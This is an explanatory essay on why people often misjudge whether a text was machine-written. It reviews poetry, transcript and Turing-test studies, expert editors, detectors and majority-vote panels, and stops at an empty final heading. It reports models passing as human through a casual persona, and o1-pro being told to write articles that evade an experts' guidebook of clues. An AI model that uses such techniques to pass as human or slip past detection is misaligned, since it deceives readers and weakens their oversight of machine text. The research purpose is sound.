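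The quality argument can hold even if Davis is right about the poems, because raters in the model of quality scores go by their own impression. Their accuracy can fall below 50 percent when they prefer the machine's text, even if critics would not. Davis accepts that the readers in the study found the imitations more appealing and agrees with Porter and Machery about why. Of those readers, 90.4 percent read poetry a few times a year or less, and 66.8 percent were not at all familiar with the poet they were assigned.

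The study cannot support the stronger claim that the machine wrote better poetry than Whitman or Dickinson. The main advantage of the machine's poems is that people can follow them, so "more accessible" describes them better than "more impressive than human articles", the phrase used for hypothetical text in the GPT-3 paper's footnote.

The choice of poets also put the human poems at a disadvantage. Davis remarks that, with the possible exception of Chaucer, these poets were not aiming at mass appeal, and that readers might have preferred Tennyson, Kipling or Robert Frost to the imitations. This resembles the skeptic's complaint about unfair comparison texts, except that the human texts here are demanding rather than careless. Readers who mistake difficulty for a machine's incoherence will attribute difficult human writing to a machine.

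Untrained readers disagreed with critics long before language models existed. Davis recalls a 1929 experiment by the critic I. A. Richards in which students commented on 13 poems without knowing who had written them. By George Orwell's account, several praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes, while a sonnet by John Donne was poorly received. People wrote all the poems, so the students' taste can't have had anything to do with machines.

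*What genre of writing is AI-generated poetry?* (Jessica, 2024), a statistics blog post by a researcher who once studied experimental poetry, connects this taste with how companies train chatbots. The people who choose between a model's answers during training are usually not experts. If they prefer plain, regular verse, training will push the model toward it and away from the difficulty that wins poets prizes. General readers could then rate the model's poems above the human average while poets rate them far below it. She suspects that something similar happens with academic writing.

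### Readers of other people's conversations

A second study, *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), reports below-chance accuracy in judging conversations. It used 500 transcripts from the 2023 experiment in which each questioner talked to one partner. Half of these partners were people. The others were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with various instructions, or ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Each of 109 students read 50 transcripts and judged whether the partner was a person or a machine, without being able to ask questions.

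The students were right 48.6 percent of the time, while the original questioners had been right in 64.8 percent of the same conversations. In the abstract, Rathi and colleagues describe the students' accuracy as below chance, but they compared it only with the scores of the questioners and two language models, not with 50 percent.

It does not pass that test convincingly. If all 5,450 judgments were independent, the standard error would be 0.68 points and 48.6 percent would be 2.1 standard errors below chance, just enough to count as significant. But the same students and transcripts recur throughout the data. If the students' true accuracy varied by 7 points and the transcripts' pass rates by 12, as in the earlier examples, the standard error would rise to about 1.1 points, and luck would produce a result this far from 50 percent about one time in five. The actual differences between transcripts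 were probably larger, because almost nobody took ELIZA for a person.

Two later passages in the paper give the students' accuracy as 58.2 percent. This is probably a mistake, because 58.2 percent is the pass rate of the human partners. The 48.6 percent figure fits both the abstract and the main results.

An average over such different programs says little anyway. Students took the most successful version of GPT-4 for a person 78 percent of the time and real people 58.2 percent of the time. In a balanced test with only these two, accuracy would be

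½(58.2 + 22) = 40.1 percent.

The overall score of 48.6 percent mostly reflects how many conversations with each program were in the sample. If the sample had included only people and ELIZA, which students recognized 85 percent of the time, the score would have been 71.6 percent.

The result for the best version of GPT-4 is much firmer. Students judged it human more often than they did real people, by more than nine standard errors according to the researchers' calculation. Answer bias cannot explain the gap, since the same students judged both. The researchers picked this version because it had done best with the original questioners, not because it fooled students. Those questioners took it for a person only 50.9 percent of the time in these transcripts.

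The students read the same words as the questioners, so the quality of the writing cannot explain why GPT-4 did so much better with the students. Unlike the students, the questioners could choose what to ask and see how long a reply took. They were also different people, recruited through social media, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the students being unable to ask questions.

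Students' reasons for "human" verdicts had more to do with style than quality. The most common were plausible answers and an informal tone. Many students said they first checked formality and grammar, and later became suspicious of excessive slang and informality. Their accuracy rose slightly over the 50 transcripts, although nobody told them whether they were right.

Oddly, they did worse on longer conversations. Rathi and colleagues suggest that this is because questioners in the original experiment could stop early. Questioners may have done so once the partner had given itself away, which would leave the clearest evidence in the short transcripts.

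### Language models as judges

Rathi and colleagues also gave the transcripts to two language models, which made the same mistake more often. GPT-3.5 was right 31.4 percent of the time and GPT-4 36.4 percent. With 500 transcripts, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so both scores are far below chance.

GPT-4 judged real people to be human only 34.8 percent of the time, but judged the best GPT-4 partner to be human 70.9 percent of the time. It did not give every partner the same label, and both models identified ELIZA as a machine every time. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the models judge human writing by the same patterns that guide their own output, so they label text like their own as human.

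GPT-4's accuracy rose from 36.4 to 58 percent when it saw 50 transcripts in a row, together with its own earlier answers. The standard error is 7 points, so 58 percent is clearly better than 36.4 but not clearly above 50. GPT-4 received no corrections, so it must have improved just by having other conversations for comparison.

### What a persona does

Jones and Bergen's paired tests, published in a journal in May 2026, produced the lowest accuracy for human raters. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that 126 students and 158 online participants took part, some as questioners and others as the human partners. Each person completed eight rounds, according to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the conversations to test language models as judges.

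Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two sets of instructions. The short version said only that the model was taking part in a Turing test. The longer one added a *persona*, or character to play, of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Questioners chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time with the persona and 36 percent of the time without it. For Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, the figures were 56 and 38 percent.

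The persona therefore lowered the questioners' accuracy against GPT-4.5 from 64 to 27 percent. The earlier formula for paired tests, Φ((μH − μM)/√2), can convert these accuracies into differences in average score if the scores measure how human a partner seems rather than how good the text is. GPT-4.5 seemed less human than the real people by about 0.5 standard deviations without the persona and more human by about 0.9 with it.

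The model was the same in both cases, so its ability to write fluent English cannot explain the difference. The persona did not make its messages more impressive either. Questioners tended to judge a partner human if the partner made small typing errors, didn't know about some topic, or answered directly without sounding formal. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make.

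This is the best evidence that matching raters' expectations can push a group far below chance without better writing. Models still differ in how well they play the character, since Llama had the same persona as GPT-4.5 and reached only 56 percent. Jones and Bergen also didn't have anyone rate the conversations for quality. Questioners may have enjoyed talking to the shy young person more than to a paid stranger who typed short answers, and in a chat that could count as quality.

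A later version of the experiment gave 205 new participants 15 minutes instead of five. Questioners chose GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time and Llama 56 percent, so they were right 41 percent of the time with GPT-5 and 44 percent with Llama. A rate of 59 percent differs reliably from 50 only if it comes from about 120 or more games. Questioners chose GPT-5 less often than they had chosen GPT-4.5, which could be due to the longer conversations, the different model or the different participants.

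### A newer model in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a paired test in Finland in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. They had expected people to do better than chance, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. Judges sent a question to a person and to the model, saw both answers, and chose the one they thought was human. After at least three questions, they made a final decision.

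Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and had it write its own instructions, rather than writing a persona themselves. They added only a requirement to match the length of the human answer. This approach made the test easier to repeat elsewhere. It is also relevant to Bergen's remark that models can appear human but may not be so good at working out how to do so.

In 36 games, 17 final decisions were correct, 16 were wrong, and three were treated as undecided because the judge was not at all sure. Excluding the undecided games, 52 percent of decisions were correct, with a margin of error of about 17 points. The test was too small to tell whether this model does as well as GPT-4.5 with its persona.

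The judges' reasons are more informative. The researchers sorted the 178 judgments on single questions by what each judge had relied on. They then took the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a share of all answers including undecided ones:

| What the judge relied on | Judgments | Correct minus wrong, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, feelings, tastes and other signs of a self | 73 | +0.14 |
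| Language style, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known abilities and limits of language models | 24 | +0.29 |
| Physical presence in the world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judgments based on language style included about 20 more wrong answers than right ones, while judgments on all other grounds combined included about 16 more right answers than wrong ones. The total was near chance because one misleading cue offset several useful ones.

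The most common mistake was to take colloquial Finnish as a sign that a person had written the text. In one example, a judge pointed to a missing comma and a casual word form, roughly the Finnish equivalent of "gonna". Half of the judges looked at language style first.

Judges chose their own methods, so they may have relied on style when the answers offered nothing else to go on. That would explain a score near zero, but not one well below it. The two researchers also agreed only moderately on how to categorize the judgments. Still, the false-belief view predicts this pattern, because people think a machine writes formally and the model wrote its instructions as if to account for that.

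In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked to and judged one another. Participants still sometimes took models for people, but this finding doesn't show whether they judged models to be human more often than they judged real people to be human.

### How rare such results are

A list of striking experiments can make scores below chance look more common than they are. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 in which people tried to recognize AI-generated text, pictures or voices. Some contained two sets of results, giving 34 estimates of accuracy. The 95 percent confidence interval was entirely above 50 percent for eight estimates and entirely below it for only one, from a study in which people judged whether social media accounts were bots.

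If people in all 34 cases had simply been guessing, about 2.5 percent of the intervals, or 0.85 of them, would be expected to fall entirely below 50 percent by luck, so the one that did is no evidence that any of these groups misread the signs. Eight intervals fell entirely above 50 percent, far more than luck would produce. Only two of the 24 estimates for text were clearly above chance, so most groups of readers seem to be close to guessing.

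Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, even when each rater made many judgments. This cautious choice makes the intervals wide, so the review may have missed some real effects. Porter and Machery's study came out too early for the review, but by this method its interval would be about 44 to 49 percent, entirely below half. The interval around the 48.6 percent from Rathi and colleagues would include half, because 109 raters give a margin of more than nine points on either side. The review also has gaps because Ramos searched a single database and screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 results.

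In the lowest result in the review, 20 university instructors had a 28 percent chance of recognizing a machine translation. This figure covers only the machine's translations, so instructors who answered "human" 72 percent of the time without reading anything would have done equally well.

In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 504 participants to judge short pieces of news on two sliding scales, one from human to machine and one from true to fake. Participants recognized generated text 44.6 percent of the time when its content was true and 58.6 percent when it was fake. The first figure is below 50 percent, but Loth and colleagues give no matching figure for true news written by people.

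The two figures may differ because people take false content as a sign of a machine and true content as a sign of a person. People who did this would also be more likely to recognize true news written by humans as human, so their accuracy on true news as a whole could be 50 percent or higher. A constant habit of answering "human" cannot explain the difference between the two figures.

The 44.6 percent is also hard to reconcile with the overall rate at which Loth and colleagues say participants recognized generated text, 58.4 percent. A weighted average of 44.6 and 58.6 equals 58.4 only if nearly 99 percent of the judgments were about fake text. Their counts for the individual models add up to 2,355 judgments, so either the lower figure rests on only a few dozen answers or the published numbers describe different sets of judgments.

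The table compares the main results. For paired tests, accuracy already takes answer bias into account.

| Study | Texts | Raters | Overall accuracy | Answer bias separated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery | 50 poems and 50 imitations by ChatGPT-3.5 | 1,634 | 46.6% | Yes |
| Rathi and colleagues | 500 transcripts, half with programs | 109 students | 48.6% | Yes |
| Jones and Bergen, GPT-4.5 with persona | Five-minute paired chats | Questioners from a pool of 284 | 27% | Yes |
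| Jones and Bergen, GPT-4.5 without persona | Five-minute paired chats | Same pool | 64% | Yes |
| Jones and Bergen, GPT-5 with persona | 15-minute paired chats | Questioners from a pool of 205 | 41% | Yes |
| Segersven and Henttonen | Paired answers in Finnish from ChatGPT 5.2 | 36 | 52% of decided games | Yes |
| Loth and colleagues | News in four languages | 504 | Only 44.6% on true generated news | No |
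| Translation study in Ramos | English to Arabic translations | 20 instructors | Only 28% on machine translations | No |

The strongest evidence that whole groups score below chance comes from the poems and the conversations with GPT-4.5. Readers liked the machine's poems better, which fits the quality argument, although a belief that machines write nonsense would explain the result equally well. In the conversations, telling GPT-4.5 to be casual moved the judges' score from well above chance to far below it, which suggests that their expectations were the cause. The judges could also question GPT-4.5 to try to expose it, whereas the poetry readers only had the poems to read. The two results may well have different causes.

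### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To separate the effect of writing quality from the effect of matching readers' expectations of human writing, a researcher would need generated texts that have one without the other. Some would be better written than the human texts but sound the way people think machines sound. Others would be worse written but have features people associate with human authors, such as slang, typing errors and personal details.

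The earlier formula for several cues gives predictions. Let q be the machine's lead in quality and c its lead in matching people's expectations of human writing, both in standard deviations. If raters give these the weights u and v, accuracy in a single-text test is

Φ(−(uq + vc) / (2√(u² + v²))).

With leads and deficits of half a standard deviation, the predictions are:

| Generated texts, compared with the human ones | Raters use only quality | Raters use only expectations | Raters use both equally |
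|---|---|---|---|
| Better written and closer to expectations | 40% | 40% | 36% |
| Better written but further from expectations | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Worse written but closer to expectations | 60% | 40% | 50% |

All three kinds of rater score below chance in the first row, so researchers cannot tell them apart using only such texts, but can by adding texts from the other two rows. If raters scored 50 percent in both of those rows, their score in the first row would show whether they were using both cues or guessing.

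The two scores must come from different people. One group would rate quality without knowing that any text was generated, since Porter and Machery found that labels change the ratings. These readers should resemble the people who judged authorship, because Davis and casual readers would rank the same poems in opposite orders. A second group would say, before reading any of the texts, what they think a machine would or would not write, and the researchers would count those features in the texts. Jakesch and colleagues selected profiles by how human they seemed to earlier raters, but that would not be enough here, because quality may already have influenced those ratings.

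The human texts would be the same in every row. Using about 100 texts of each kind would keep the standard error from the choice of texts below one point. The researchers could also tell half of the raters, truthfully, that current models can write casually and make deliberate mistakes. If expectations cause the errors, these raters should do better than the others on the texts in the third row, where slang and typing errors had misled people. If only quality matters, the information should make no difference there.

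## Whether experience and training restore accuracy

Raters who score below chance because they follow mistaken rules should do better once they learn good ones. On this view, accuracy depends on the reader as much as on the text. The texts only limit accuracy to between (1 − TV)/2 and (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text. The best detector reaches the upper limit, and a reader who always gave the opposite answer to that detector would score at the lower one. One person can therefore score far above 50 percent and another far below it on the same articles.

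### Raters who edit machine text

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first hired five freelancers to judge 60 nonfiction articles. Half came from American newspapers, magazines and a news agency, and GPT-4o wrote the other half to match. The raters labeled each article human or AI-generated, gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5, and explained their answer in a paragraph. They did not see the titles and were not told which answers were right.

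Four of the five did not use language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. They recognized 57 percent of the generated articles but also mistook about half of the human ones for generated, so their accuracy was about 52 percent. They still felt sure, with an average confidence of 4.03. The fifth edited text from language models every day and judged 58 of the 60 articles correctly.

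The four weaker raters included a writer and a copywriter, so writing for a living was apparently not enough. Another of the four worked in finance and used chatbots daily, so frequent use was apparently not enough either. The fifth rater had both kinds of experience, but results from five people can only suggest that the combination matters.

Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth rater. They recruited ten professional writers and editors who often used language models and had edited their output. As a trial, each judged five articles that at most two of the original five raters had got right. Five of the ten recruits got at least four right and went on to judge the rest of the 60 articles. Four of them scored 90 percent or more, and those four and the fifth rater became the study's five experts.

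These five people therefore do not represent frequent users in general. But failing the trial is only weak evidence that the other recruits were poor judges. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time would still fail a five-article trial about one time in four, and these articles were unusually hard.

Selecting the best scorers can also make lucky people look skilled, but the experts then judged 240 new articles in four more rounds. The next table gives their accuracy, calculated from the published figures for each expert.

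| Generated articles | Average accuracy of the five experts | Lowest individual accuracy | Errors by majority vote, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 90% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 75% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 88% | 0 |
| o1-pro | 88% | 58% | 1 |
| o1-pro, "humanized" | 83% | 48% | 0 |

For the paraphrased articles, GPT-4o reworded its own text sentence by sentence. The experts had learned to spot invented names such as Sarah Thompson, so the researchers also had the model use the names in the human-written article. For the "humanized" articles, they paid the experts to list the clues they looked for and compiled the lists into a guidebook. They gave the guidebook to o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and told it to write articles that would get past a reader who used the guidebook.

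The experts' majority vote misjudged one of the 300 articles, which o1-pro had written and they took for human. Individually, the experts were right about 91 percent of the time. If five such people made their mistakes independently, their majority would misjudge two of the 300, so the experts can rarely have misjudged the same articles. Voting lowers accuracy among people who mostly follow a mistaken rule. If five people are each right 40 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right only 32 percent of the time.

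### What the experts noticed

Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the experts' explanations by the clues they mentioned. An explanation could mention several.

| Clue | Share of explanations | What the experts took as a sign of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Overused words such as "testament" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | Repeated patterns, such as "not only ... but also" and lists of three |
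| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Hardly any errors |
| Originality | 24% | Safe writing without surprises or humor |
| Quotations | 22% | Speakers who all sound formal and alike |
| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation or irrelevant detail |
| Formatting | 15% | Very uniform headings, lists and paragraphs |
| Conclusions | 13% | Tidy, optimistic summaries |
| Formality | 12% | Few contractions and little slang |
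| Names and titles | 12% | The same names again and again, and the same title for everyone |

The experts cited factual errors in only 7 percent of their explanations. They also looked for different things, which helps explain why they rarely made the same mistakes. One expert noticed that about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude included someone called Emily or Sarah, while another often considered whether the quotations sounded natural.

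The less experienced raters considered some of the same features as the experts but drew different conclusions. They thought people write more grammatically than machines, while the experts knew that people make more mistakes. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts knew which words the models overused. They also attributed neutral writing to AI and so misjudged many human articles, since journalists often write neutrally too. In terms of the model of several cues, the experts had reversed the sign of some weights and reduced others to zero, as the false-belief view predicts.

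People's explanations may leave out what guided them, and the "humanized" articles offer a partial check. The researchers gave o1-pro a guidebook of the clues the experts had listed and told it to avoid them, yet four of the five experts still recognized between 87 and 100 percent of its articles. GPT-4o, using the same guidebook to detect these articles, recognized one of the 30. o1-pro had left some signs, such as calling people "Dr." or "Prof." more often than journalists do, but the experts probably also noticed things they had never listed.

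### An older result about people and software

Trained and untrained readers already differed when the text came from GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2020), raters saw the first 16 word pieces (words or parts of words) of a passage and guessed whether a person or a machine had written it. They then saw twice as much and guessed again, and continued this way until they had seen all 192 word pieces.

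Crowd workers were right about half the time, even after reading the whole passage. More than 70 percent of the answers they marked as definite were "human", although half of the passages came from GPT-2. University students did the same task after going through ten examples as a group with the researchers. Their accuracy on the longest passages was 71.4 percent, and the best students reached 85 percent or more. Their definite answers were almost evenly divided between human and machine.

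It is hard to say how much of this came from the examples, because the students may have read more carefully than the crowd workers or been better at the task from the start. Three examples helped little when Clark and colleagues trained crowd workers on GPT-3's text.

The study's second finding concerns how a program turns a model's predictions into text. At each step, GPT-2 gives a probability to each of about 50,000 word pieces. The simplest method draws the next piece at random according to these probabilities. Thousands of pieces are each very unlikely, but their combined probability can be noticeable. If it were 2 percent at every step, the chance of drawing none of them in 192 steps would be 0.98^192, or about 2 percent. Nearly every passage would then contain at least one odd choice, and people quickly notice the strange phrases and contradictions that result.

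*Top-k sampling* avoids this by allowing only the k most likely pieces, in this case 40. Most of the odd choices disappear, but so do many of the unusual words that people use. At the start of a passage, the 500 most common choices covered about 80 percent of what the program wrote, while covering the same share of human text took at least 1,100. A reader doesn't notice that a passage has slightly too many common words. Software can learn to detect this excess from many examples, and Ippolito and colleagues trained theirs on half a million passages.

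They also tested *nucleus sampling*, which keeps just enough of the most likely pieces for their combined probability to reach a fixed threshold, here 96 percent.

| How the program chose words | Accuracy of the students | Accuracy of the software |
|---|---|---|
| From all word pieces | 71% | 79% |
| Nucleus sampling | 77% | 81% |
| Top-k sampling | 64% | 88% |

Software most easily detected the top-k passages, which people found hardest to identify. Its 88 percent accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.76 between the human and top-k passages, while the students' 64 percent required a distance of only 0.28. The students missed most of the evidence, and careful reading would not have revealed it.

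### Expertise that does not help

Professionals can know a subject well without knowing how machines write about it, and those in the studies that Ramos reviewed mostly stayed near chance. Twenty oral and maxillofacial surgeons correctly identified the authorship of manuscripts in their own field 54 percent of the time, and 17 people who read medical school applications were right about 56 percent of personal statements. Sixty-three university lecturers did slightly better, recognizing 57 percent of generated academic texts and 64 percent of human ones.

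Subject knowledge could even lower accuracy if it leads people to assume that good writing is human. According to Ramos, evaluators in three of the studies often mistook generated documents for human writing and considered them better written, as the quality argument predicts. But two raters of applications to a physical therapy program identified generated statements with 97 and 99 percent accuracy, so professional readers can differ greatly in how well they detect generated text.

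In the poetry study, experience with poetry did not improve accuracy. This is weak evidence about experts, because few participants read poetry often. Ramos also lists a test in which two poetry critics both identified the AI poem, but two people guessing between two poems would both be right a quarter of the time.

Earlier studies that Chein and colleagues summarize also had mixed results. Art students were no better than other students at recognizing generated poetry, and college teachers were no better than their students at recognizing generated writing. But people with more experience of haiku judged haiku more accurately, and doctoral students in computer science did much better with scientific abstracts than with encyclopedia-style articles. Familiarity with a particular kind of text may help more than general education.

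Chein and colleagues tested whether several personal traits predicted accuracy. Empathy made no difference. Performance on a test of attention and self-control had no clear link with accuracy on single texts, although people who made fewer errors on it did better when comparing social media comments. Nonverbal reasoning was the best predictor. Raters who scored one standard deviation higher in it had a sensitivity about 0.17 higher, which would raise the accuracy of a typical rater without answer bias from about 58 to 61 percent. Nonverbal reasoning accounts for roughly 9 percent of the differences between people.

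Heavier users of smartphones and social media were more likely to mistake generated texts for human writing, though they were not clearly worse at telling generated and human texts apart. They had probably seen more machine text than other people had, but mostly without knowing what it was. The experts in the study by Russell and colleagues had edited text they knew was machine-written, which is a form of feedback.

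In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), readers who said they knew more about fake news were more accurate at identifying the source of news texts, with a correlation of 0.35. Accuracy also improved over the first 15 to 20 texts, then declined after about 30, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. These results may not show that expertise or practice helps people tell the sources apart, because about 98 percent of the texts were machine-generated. Anyone who simply grew more suspicious would have become more accurate. The published counts are also inconsistent. The paper reports that 1,054 people each judged at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000 judgments, but it counts only 2,318.

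### When a learned clue stops working

A rule learned from one model can fail on the next. One of the five experts, a British copyeditor, scored 90 percent on the GPT-4o articles and 97 percent on the paraphrased ones, but only 58 percent with o1-pro and 48 percent with the "humanized" articles. The copyeditor had learned to treat contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used them often. In the last round, the copyeditor called 59 of the 60 articles human and wrongly judged the remaining one, which a person had written, to be machine-written.

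A score of 48 percent is only one article below half, so it is not reliable evidence of misreading. It mostly reflects an answer bias that the misleading cue produced. Another expert, who relied on words typical of ChatGPT and had never used Claude, missed a fifth of Claude's articles and wrongly labeled 30 percent of the human articles in the same round as AI.

Models from different companies still write differently. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested whether current language models could identify which company's model had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A reader who knows one company's style may therefore be unprepared for another's.

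Software can make the same mistake in a more extreme form. The program that Ippolito and colleagues trained on top-k passages correctly classified 90 percent of new top-k passages, but only 43.8 percent of passages for which the generator could choose from all word pieces, well below chance. It had probably learned to treat common words as a sign of machine writing, and choosing from all word pieces produces more rare words. People who learn what one model sounds like could in principle score below chance on another.

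Training a model further on a particular author's books may remove the clues altogether. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, clichés accounted for about 16 percent of the trained writers' dislike of detectable passages before this fine-tuning, and close to zero afterwards. These writers also judged the fine-tuned model's passage closer to the author's style than the human imitation was about 74 percent of the time.

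The study does not measure how well experts detect fine-tuned text, but Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New Yorker* report that even accomplished novelists had trouble telling such imitations from human writing. Producing more of them would be cheap, at a median of $81 per author for fine-tuning and generation.

Showing a model examples without further training has a smaller effect. The research organization Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. It used 495 passages that 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had published before 2022. It had three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write passages on similar topics, either from a short request or in an author's style after reading five of that author's passages.

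| Generated text that the detectors missed | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a short request | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| In an author's style, all genres | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| In an author's style, fiction only | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| In an author's style, scientific writing only | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss, and counting it as a success would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10 to 6 percent. Even so, imitation clearly made detection harder, especially in scientific writing, where authors may have fewer personal habits for a detector to compare. The test included no human readers, and people might find other genres harder.

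Most generated text still differs greatly from human text. Desai and colleagues tested current models as detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97 percent of the fully generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. For sources like these, the total variation distance between human and generated text must be about 0.97 or more, so near-perfect detection is possible in principle. The gap between that limit and ordinary readers' accuracy therefore comes from the readers. Some of the evidence may lie in patterns that only software can learn, as with top-k sampling, but the models' explanations for their answers included many features that earlier research had already found in AI writing.

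Telling a model to hide its style can also backfire. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), researchers had language models rework people's posts. Readers suspected AI in 38.7 percent of the posts that a model had only been told to refine, and in 44.6 percent when it had also been told not to sound like AI. They suspected posts reworked by Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than those reworked by a small Google model, whatever the instructions. But their overall accuracy was close to chance, so they may have noticed a model's style without being able to tell it from a person's.

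Russell and colleagues tested experts on text from 2024 models, and those experts might not do as well with current ones. Newer tests of skilled readers have mostly involved professionals in other fields or, in the test of translated novels discussed earlier, keen readers who did little better than chance. A direct test would ask people who edit current models' text every day to judge a balanced set of articles by those models, models they have never used and models fine-tuned on individual authors.

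### What feedback can teach

In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, feedback raised the Czech raters' accuracy from 55 to 65 percent, although the researchers gave no advice about what to look for. The feedback also largely removed the raters' tendency to make the most mistakes when they felt most certain.

Feedback should help when a rater relies on a single informative cue but reads it backwards. Suppose human texts average 0.6 standard deviations higher on the cue, but the rater takes it as a sign of a machine. In a paired test, the rater will be right Φ(−0.6/√2), or 34 percent, of the time. If the rater then learns the answer after each of 17 pairs, notes which text had more of the cue, and adopts whichever rule fitted most of the pairs, he or she has a 92 percent chance of adopting the correct rule. A rater who uses that rule will be right 66 percent of the time.

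If human texts lead by only 0.1 standard deviations, the same procedure finds the correct rule 59 percent of the time, and the correct rule gives an accuracy of 53 percent. If there is no difference, people can learn nothing from the answers. Feedback can therefore reverse a mistaken rule only while the texts differ in a way people can notice. The smaller the difference, the more examples people need, and a new model may change that difference before they have seen enough.

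This may be why feedback helped in the Czech experiment but not with the job profiles that Jakesch and colleagues studied. The Czech texts all came from one version of GPT-4o with fixed settings, so the same patterns were likely to recur. The job profiles were short, and even the program with better rules classified only 59 percent of that study's profiles correctly. The Czech experiment did not test whether raters could apply what they had learned to texts from another model.

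Ordinary readers rarely learn whether they were right. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. In 4.4 percent of the reviews, the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. The share was higher for books about generative AI, at 13 of 37 reviews. Some of these reviewers had concrete reasons, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow or formulaic writing.

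In critical reviews, reviewers who mentioned AI authorship complained more about shallow content than those who did not, by 0.9 standard deviations. Many readers evidently still associate poor writing with machines, which complements the belief that good writing comes from people. Dibia could not establish who had written the books, so nobody knows how many of these suspicions were correct. A reviewer who mistakes a dull human author for a machine will usually not find out, and so has no reason to stop treating dull writing as a sign of a machine.

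## What this means for using human judges to check machine text

Organizations ask human judges to tell whether a machine wrote a text, rank the quality of machine text and find its errors. Accuracy below 50 percent means that judges are failing at the first task. It also undermines a common way of ranking quality, in which "as good as human" is the highest mark, because machine text that people take for human more often than real human writing has exceeded that mark. It is much weaker evidence that judges can't find errors, since a reader who is wrong about the author may still notice a wrong date. But trusting whatever reads well could cause people both to misjudge who wrote a text and to miss its errors.

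### Why more judges can make things worse

An organizer who distrusts a single judge will often ask several and take the majority answer. Suppose n is odd and each of n judges is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is the sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

In Porter and Machery's poetry study, a judge had a 0.466 probability of being correct. If five such judges voted independently, the majority would be right 44 percent of the time (0.289 for exactly three correct answers, 0.126 for four and 0.022 for five). With 101 judges, that would fall to about 25 percent. Voting strengthens the tendency judges already have, which is why it worked so well for the five experts whose majority misjudged only one of 300 articles.

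Real judges' errors are correlated because they read the same texts and share some beliefs. A very large panel gives the answer that most people would give about each text, so its accuracy is the share of texts that most people judge correctly. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that the share of people who are right about a poem averages 46.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 12 points across poems. The majority would then judge 39 percent of the poems correctly, and the accuracy of even an enormous panel would not fall below that.

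| Judges on the panel | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy if poems vary by 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47% |
| 5 | 44% | 44% |
| 101 | 25% | 40% |
| 1,001 | 2% | 39% |

Here the shared errors limit the damage, but they can also make a panel score below chance when its members individually score above it. Suppose 95 percent of people judge each of four easy texts correctly, but only 40 percent judge each of six harder texts correctly. A single judge is right 62 percent of the time on average, while a large panel deciding by majority vote gets only the four easy texts right and scores 40 percent.

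Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019), in *Judge the Judges*, tested voting on 3,600 product reviews, half from Amazon and half from 12 text-generating programs that predate GPT-3. Five of their 900 crowd workers judged each review. The last column of the table gives the accuracy the formula predicts if the five made independent errors and all reviews of the same kind were equally hard to judge.

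| Reviews | One judge | Majority of five | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 79% | 88% | 93% |
| Generated | 54% | 57% | 58% |
| All | 67% | 73% | 76% |

Majority voting improved accuracy, though less than it would have if the judges' errors had been independent. About three quarters of the gain came from judging human reviews correctly. The judges leaned towards calling reviews real, so their majority recognised more of the human reviews but still missed 43 percent of the generated ones. The panel therefore improved less at catching generated reviews than the overall figure suggests.

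A panel that decides by majority vote can recognize fewer texts from newer models than a single rater would. The raters in the study by Clark and colleagues recognized only about 36 percent of GPT-3's texts. If five such raters voted and made independent errors, the panel would recognize about 25 percent. Accuracy on human texts would rise by as much as accuracy on machine texts fell, so overall accuracy would stay at 50 percent.

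### When reversing the answers works

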